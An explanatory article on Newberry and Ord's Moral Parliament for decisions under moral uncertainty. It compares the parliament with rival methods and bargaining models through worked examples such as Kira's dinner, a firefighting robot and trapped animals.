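The argument is now the first essay after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Thorstad disputes Newberry's count of future lives but accepts that longtermism seems to have held when Congress funded the original survey, according to trammell's 2025 forum answer *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*. Trammell complains that Thorstad doesn't then consider better asteroid monitoring today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor would need to expect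 about 10¹⁷ future lives for a donation to that work to do as much good as one to bednets. That is nearly a thousand times Newberry's Earth-bound total. A credence of about 1 in 10 billion that people will fully settle the Solar System would be enough to reach that number, so the case for funding more searches depends on whether such small probabilities should guide decisions.

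## What did Newberry and Toby Ord propose for acting under moral uncertainty?

Newberry and Ord proposed that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the theories they find plausible, and do what the parliament would decide. They call this the Moral Parliament.

Small probabilities create a problem for acting under moral uncertainty, as they do in the case for further asteroid searches. A moral theory that someone thinks very unlikely can still dominate their decisions if the stakes under that theory are high enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Newberry and Ord wanted a method that avoids it without ignoring stakes.

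### Kira's Dinner

In their main example, a diner named Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Three of the four moral views she finds plausible are forms of utilitarianism, which permit only the dish that produces the most welfare. Human Welfare counts only people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts animals such as pigs, but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts clams too. The fourth, No Pork, is an absolute rule against eating pork.

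| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Chance it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | 40% |
| Linguine | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | 50% |
| Curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | 30% |

The simplest method, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence, so Kira would order the pie. But the answer depends on how finely she divides the theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests. Each version gets 9%, so egoism has the highest credence, and this person may have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

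My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the dish most likely to be permissible, the linguine. But it ignores the stakes. Human Welfare forbids the curry only because Kira would enjoy it a little less, while Animal Welfare forbids the linguine because of what happens to the clams. The method treats both dishes simply as forbidden.

Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness does take stakes into account. Each theory scores each dish, and Kira picks the dish with the highest average score, weighted by her credences. This method has the most support of the three, and Ord himself argued for it in a 2020 book with MacAskill and Krister Bykvist. Newberry and Ord think it would probably recommend the curry. If the three utilitarian views measure Kira's enjoyment on the same scale, the curry beats the linguine when the harm to the clams is more than eight times as bad as her loss of enjoyment. The factor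 is eight because she has 80% credence in views that count her enjoyment and only 10% in a view that counts the clams.

That calculation works only because those three views share a unit. There is no widely accepted way to compare a loss of welfare with breaking an absolute rule like No Pork. The method is also fanatical, meaning that a theory with very low credence can determine the choice if its values are extreme enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), which cites Newberry and Ord's paper, gives the example of a firefighting robot. The robot can save one person it sees in a burning room, or break down a door behind which there is a 50% chance of finding four people. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the door −1 and the visible person −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that scores the door −10,000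 and the visible person −1,000. The weighted averages are about −101 for the door and −12 for the visible person, so the robot saves the visible person despite its 99% credence in the theory that favours the door.

Szabo and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the highest median score instead, again weighted by credence. They prove that this is never fanatical. With only two theories, though, the result always matches the more probable one, regardless of the stakes, just as it does under My Favourite Theory.

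### Delegates and a pretend lottery

In the Moral Parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. Kira's parliament has 100 delegates: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The delegates bargain before they vote. They can propose new options, agree on a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Each then casts one vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this kind of lottery proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

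The pretence gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose two theories have 51 and 49 delegates, and each scores its own favourite option at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Under ordinary majority rule, the 51 would get their favourite without bargaining. If they believe a lottery will decide, they expect a score of only 0.51 from voting for their favourite, so the compromise is better for them. Newberry and Ord don't hold a real lottery because it would sometimes pick an option that hardly any delegates supported. But when no compromise is available, the larger side wins every time, so the pretence doesn't always protect a minority.

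Bostrom (2009) had already described all these steps, including the pretend lottery, in the blog post *Moral uncertainty*. He called the model a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. In a follow-up comment, quoted in the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he said that delegates should not be allowed to blackmail each other, but that he and Ord had not fully specified this restriction or defined a rule for setting the agenda.

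Newberry and Ord's paper therefore adds more arguments than new mechanisms. They name the voting rule, work through an example, compare the parliament with its rivals and set out objections, though they don't discuss blackmail. They also show that the rivals can be seen as parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. My Favourite Option lets delegates approve as many options as they like but make no deals. Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness has delegates score every option and picks the one with the highest total. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to set the agenda, convening the parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly clear.

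### Would Kira's parliament choose the curry?

Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while 60 strongly object to the pie and 10 to the linguine. They don't derive this result, and they say the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

The votes favor the linguine instead. The 40 delegates for Human Welfare and the 30 for Vertebrate Welfare prefer it to the curry, because they see no significant harm in eating clams and want Kira to enjoy her meal. Only the 10 Animal Welfare delegates prefer the curry, and the 20 No Pork delegates have no preference between the two. The curry is the worst result for Human Welfare, so its delegates would rather leave the choice to the lottery than agree to it.

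The Human Welfare delegates might agree to the linguine. Suppose they rate the pie at 10, the linguine at 6 and the curry at 0, and the No Pork delegates initially plan to vote for the curry. The pie then has 40 votes and the other dishes have 30 each, which gives Human Welfare an expected rating of 5.8. If 20 Human Welfare delegates and all 20 No Pork delegates switch to the linguine, it has 70 votes, the pie 20 and the curry 10. Human Welfare's expected rating rises to 6.2, and the apparent chance of Kira eating pork falls by half. If the No Pork delegates vote for the linguine from the start, it beats the pie by 50 votes to 40 without any deal. The No Pork delegates gain by holding back those votes until Human Welfare offers something, which is close to the kind of threat Bostrom wanted to rule out.

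The curry could still win if the other 60 delegates all voted for it. But the Vertebrate Welfare delegates think a lottery will decide, so they see no benefit in moving their votes from the linguine to the curry. Moving them would leave the pie's chance at 40%, and Kira would probably enjoy her dinner less. The Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer the Vertebrate Welfare delegates in return, at least when only one dinner is being decided.

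The verdict is more plausible if the parliament has other decisions to make. The Human Welfare delegates care only mildly about which dish Kira eats, so they might vote for the curry in return for support on, say, which charity she gives to. Without something to trade, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Newberry and Ord acknowledge later in the paper that a parliament that makes decisions separately can't account for which theory has more at stake in each, but they don't apply this to Kira.

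### Compromise without a common scale

The parliament's main advantage over Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness is that it doesn't require comparing scores across theories. In the example with 51 and 49 delegates, both sides would accept the compromise worth 0.7 as long as neither has more than 70% of the delegates. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten would change nothing, because its delegates would still compare the compromise with their own prospects in the lottery. Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness also picks the compromise in that range if the two scales match. After the tenfold change, it picks the compromise only when the theory with the larger scores has a credence between about 4% and 19%, and above that range it picks that theory's favourite option.

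The parliament resists fanaticism for the same reason, since a theory can't gain delegates by treating every issue as high-stakes. If the firefighting robot used a parliament, the one delegate for strict duties would have to persuade many of the other 99. Delegates for an unlikely theory can still have some influence by concentrating on the issues that matter most under that theory. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism lives selfishly but gives part of their income to research on existential risk.

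Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament can find compromises that Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness never would, but this works only if the delegates dislike risk, which Newberry and Ord don't assume. Suppose the compromise in the earlier example were worth only 0.4 to each side. Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness would never choose it, because one of the two extreme options would have a higher weighted average whatever the credences and scales. Unless the delegates disliked risk, the parliament would reject it too, at least under the voting rule Newberry and Ord prefer. With equal numbers of delegates, each side expects 0.5 from the lottery, and with unequal numbers the two sides' expected scores still add up to 1. The compromise offers only 0.8 in total, so at least one side would lose by accepting it.

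They suggest, more tentatively, that using a parliament is easier in practice than calculating expected choice-worthiness. A parliament is easier to picture, but Kira's case shows that the outcome of a negotiation can be hard to predict.

### Cycles and the scope of a decision

Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament's choices can go round in a circle. In their example, three theories, each with a third of the delegates, rank three options:

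| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The order of the votes can therefore decide the result, which makes the lack of a precise agenda rule more serious. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins, but if B faces C first and the winner faces A, A wins.

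Voting on proposals separately can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose the delegates for the three theories vote on three proposals, and each theory gains 10 from a different proposal and loses 1 from each of the other two. Every proposal fails by two to one, and every theory ends up with 0. If the delegates had considered the proposals together, they could have passed all three, and each theory would have gained 8.

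Bundling more decisions together reduces this problem, and a single vote on everything a person will ever do would remove it, but nobody could work out the result of such a vote. Newberry and Ord present this as a dilemma. Their common-sense rule is a practical way to handle the dilemma but doesn't resolve it.

They think a defect like this is almost unavoidable. Nick Beckstead showed that, for uncertainty about facts, every method has at least one of three faults: it is fanatical, it produces cyclic choices, or it is timid, meaning that it can rule out trading a prize for a slightly smaller chance of a larger one, however large. If the same holds for moral uncertainty, the cycles are a weaker reason to reject the parliament, because a method without them would be fanatical or timid.

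Newberry and Ord also accept the objection that political theorists don't agree on what an ideal parliament would look like. Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness can draw on expected utility theory, the standard account of decisions under factual uncertainty, but the Moral Parliament has no settled model to follow. Newberry and Ord suggest that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

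### Formal models of the bargaining

Newberry and Ord never say exactly how the delegates reach a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already offered a precise answer, which Newberry and Ord list among their references but don't discuss. It adapts the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and chooses the option *a* with the highest value of:

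(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

For each theory, *u* is its score for the option, *p* is the credence in that theory, and *d* is its score for the fallback, which is what happens if the bargaining fails. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's total by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

Choosing the fallback is difficult because there is no fact about what happens when imaginary talks break down. In Kira's case, the choice could determine what she eats. If the fallback is the lottery that Newberry and Ord's delegates expect, the curry is ruled out because Human Welfare ranks it below the lottery. If the fallback gives each theory the score of its worst dish, the curry still loses, because it is Human Welfare's worst dish and so gets a total of zero. But if the fallback is no dinner, the curry is the only dish that no theory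 ranks below the fallback, assuming that, on the views that count pigs and clams, the harm to them outweighs Kira's hunger.

The wrong fallback can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose a theory with 99% credence would lose 1 point by giving in, and more than 99 further points if bargaining broke down. The theory with the remaining 1% then gets its way completely, provided a breakdown is no worse for it than giving in.

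Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that the method can give different answers depending on whether someone takes decisions separately or together. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to extinction-risk work. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most. If she takes the decisions separately, the method has her toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to extinction-risk work, which scores 9 on both. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness. When they published the paper in 2024, they found bargaining neither obviously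 superior nor clearly inferior.

The closest successor to Newberry and Ord's paper replaces the parliament with a market. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposed dividing a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, and letting the theories' representatives bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop this as Moral Marketplace Theory in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Each representative can spend its share as it likes, and makes a deal only if it gains from it. Someone torn between two theories that favour different charities would therefore split the money, unless both representatives preferred a third use for it. For example, the representatives of a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it might agree to fund bednets, because if one funded fertility programmes and the other contraception,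 the effects would cancel out.

For choices that people can't divide, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery much like proportional chances voting. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it but drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credence in each, a lottery between the two theories' favourite options has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both sides agree to it. (The paper's own table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match its number of survivors, but the verdict is the same.)

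If the representatives can't agree on an option, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider either holding the lottery or, citing Newberry and Ord, taking the option most likely to win it. They don't choose between the two, and they disagree about whether it could ever be right to leave such a decision to chance. They also point out that Newberry and Ord never specify a formal model of bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues' own model counts against the curry if dinner is the only decision, because Human Welfare would do better in the lottery.

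Kaczmarek and colleagues also address how many decisions to take at once. They treat a person's options as the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can settle both of her decisions together, so she should, but nobody can settle a lifetime of decisions at once. Kira could presumably decide on a month of dinners and donations together, and the Human Welfare delegates might then gain something by accepting the curry. How much she should include depends on what counts as being able to decide, which Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open.
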